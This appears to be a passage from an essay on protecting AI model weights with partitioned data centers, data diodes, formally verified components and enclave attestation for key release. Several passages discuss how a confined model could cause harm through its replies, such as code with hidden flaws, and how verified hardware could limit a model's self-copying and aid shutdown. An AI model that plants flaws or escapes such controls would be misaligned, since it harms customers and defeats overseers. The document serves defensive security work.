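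Military networks have long controlled what leaves a partition. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, describes two tools for this. A data diode is a link that carries data in only one direction, for example from a less secret network to a more secret one. A guard is a program that checks whether the security policy allows each message.

An AI service can't rely on diodes alone, because requests must enter and replies must leave. With a separate diode for each direction, nothing can leave over the incoming link, so only the outgoing link needs a guard against theft. Ordinary network protocols don't work over this arrangement because they need acknowledgements. The sender has to add redundant data so that the receiver can repair errors without a retransmission.

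Daughety and colleagues complain that existing military systems of this kind run on software without formal proofs. They propose building one on seL4, with hardware-encrypted memory for the secret side. They describe an architecture and a proposed prototype, not a product in use. On an x86-64 server, the gaps in seL4's proofs described earlier would still apply.

In August 2026, RAND combined these ideas in a design for "secure inference data centers", which serve trained models and aim to meet Level 5. The design strictly partitions the facility, uses one-way diodes, and relies on formally verified protocols for communication between partitions. It keeps features to a minimum and applies formal methods to the critical components, from the overall concept down to the circuits.

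RAND accepts severe restrictions in return: limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A commercial service that updates its engine every few weeks, or whose agents browse the web, couldn't work under these conditions. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says operators can build such centers now with proven technologies, but advises them to begin with detailed design and prototypes. The combination of these technologies still needs testing against real attackers.

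Somebody also has to decide where the partitions belong, and a proof can't correct a plan that leaves out an important route. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) analysed an AI data center facing a hostile state using STPA, a method that starts from the losses an organisation wants to prevent. They concluded that only subject-matter experts could refine the general analysis accurately.

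RAND has also examined how much formal methods could contribute to AI infrastructure as a whole, in a study published on 4 June 2026. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) invites the public to vote on statements about that study.

### Releasing keys only to attested software

Partitions protect the weights from software inside the cluster, but if the operator rents its machines, the cloud provider could also steal them. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a machine whose memory even the operating-system kernel can't read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains how to serve a model from an enclave.

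The weights remain encrypted in storage. To load them, the enclave has to obtain the key:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the public key and hashes of the enclave's software.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the weights' key with the public key, so only this enclave can decrypt it.

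The host machine passes these messages along but can't read the key. Customers can protect their prompts similarly, by checking the attestation document and encrypting each prompt for the enclave.

The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key server runs. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but a thief who takes over the operator's administrator account (the credential route in the risk sum) could edit the service's access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the enclave. Running a key server on the operator's own machine avoids that problem, but the operator must then build the server securely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's Levels 4 and 5 effectively require the key server to run inside an enclave too, so that the key never leaves protected memory.

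The list of approved software also needs maintenance. If an operator fixes a flaw in the enclave but leaves the old version on the list, an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

### What the enclave trusts without proof

Software that passes attestation can still have flaws, and the design depends on many parts that have no complete proof:

| Trusted part | Possible failure | State of the proofs |
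|---|---|---|
| Processor and its signing key | Physical attack, side channel or leaked key | None for a complete server processor |
| Hypervisor | Escape from a virtual machine, forged attestation | Partial, on some platforms |
| GPU, firmware and driver | Another program reads protected memory | Some of NVIDIA's firmware |
| Linux, PyTorch and other libraries in the enclave | Malicious input takes over the enclave | None for the whole |
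| Build tools | Malicious code enters during the build | Verified compilers for a few languages |
| Key server | Accepts a false attestation | A realistic target for a full proof |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend audits and red-team tests, as well as installing updates promptly and using as little outside code as possible. They also suggest reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source and compare the results. This exposes a builder who secretly adds code, but not a compiler bug that affects every build.

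RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic include physical attacks among the risks. An operator who needs to resist a hostile state should plan for physical attacks.

Confidential computing can also interfere with the message gateway. If customers encrypt their prompts for the enclave and receive encrypted replies, a gateway outside the enclave can count bytes and check destinations but can't read the messages. Format checks then have to move inside the enclave, and the small proved component that runs them would need its own protection from the serving engine.

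### Is a proved foundation worth having?

Some researchers want to use proofs for much more than enforcing partitions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that the only guaranteed way to control highly capable AI is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. If neither plan works for general AI systems, developers can fall back on proofs about the infrastructure.

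Omohundro considers the infrastructure important in its own right. He expects AI systems to produce software with safety proofs quickly and cheaply, and argues that provable hardware protections would allow hard limits on an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. A news item in the business magazine Inc. Russia supports the prediction about cost. It reports that an AI tool completed a verification project on the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500, while a similar task had taken three specialists five months.

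A good arrangement of the cluster closes the easy ways around its verified parts. This is the reply to critics who object that attackers will go around whatever has a proof. In HACMS, the red team knew exactly which parts had no proof and controlled one of them completely, yet couldn't get any further. One critic is Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, whom Inc. Russia quotes as saying that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the code. Wilson sells a competing method, but the risk sum supports his general point, since a perfect hypervisor in a badly arranged cluster removes less than one percentage point of risk.

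The critics have a stronger case about GPU memory. A GPU must hold the weights in usable form while it computes, and the firmware and driver that protect them are mostly unverified. GPUBreach extracted weights this way. A partition can keep other customers off the GPU and slow the removal of stolen data, but someone with physical access might take the data directly from the hardware. At Level 5, the objection holds until vendors can prove much more about their GPUs or protect them physically.

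A confined model can also do harm through the replies it is allowed to send. It could give a customer dangerous instructions, or write code with a hidden flaw that the customer then runs elsewhere. This is hard to prevent because nobody has defined a harmful reply precisely enough for a proved gateway to check for one. The gateway can limit a reply's length and destination, but not its meaning. By contrast, in the last phase of HACMS, researchers added a proved geofence, which overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave a set area. Neither malware from a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave that area. The geofence works because a position is a few numbers and the permitted area has a precise boundary.

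Defenders of the fallback can accept this objection and still value the partition. A model that can act only through monitored replies is easier to supervise and shut down than one that can copy itself to another machine. The operator still needs filters, human review and tests of the model's behavior, and it would be a mistake to spend less on them because the layer underneath is verified.

### Serving first, training later

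These designs suit serving much better than training. A serving cluster can run the same software for weeks, uses weights that don't change, and returns small amounts of text. In a training cluster, researchers change the code every day and examine intermediate results, thousands of machines exchange large amounts of data, and each checkpoint writes the complete weights to storage.

Training clusters also contain more to steal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists model weights, proprietary algorithms and training data, and names capable states and sophisticated insiders as the likely attackers. The FAR.AI talk *Security* says that developers sometimes still store weights outside the data center, on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expects this to become less common.

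An extra copy of the weights can cancel the benefit of a partition. If a thief has a 12% chance of stealing the weights from the training cluster, the total risk rises from 8% to 1 − 0.92 × 0.88, or 19.0%, which is more than the 18.0% for the original serving cluster with no partition.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover the design of confidential training but mentions two approaches. An operator can harden the training machines, encrypt the finished weights and destroy the unencrypted copies, or it can run the training itself inside enclaves. Destroying the copies is feasible now and requires no proofs.

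A training cluster can also borrow parts of the partitioned design. Researchers could submit code and receive error curves and test scores through a gateway with a daily limit. Tools for examining the weights would run inside the partition. Finished weights would leave only encrypted, through one small program that sends them to the serving cluster. These measures would make theft harder, but they wouldn't stop an insider from changing the training code to produce a harmful model. Operators would still need a second person to review each change to that code.
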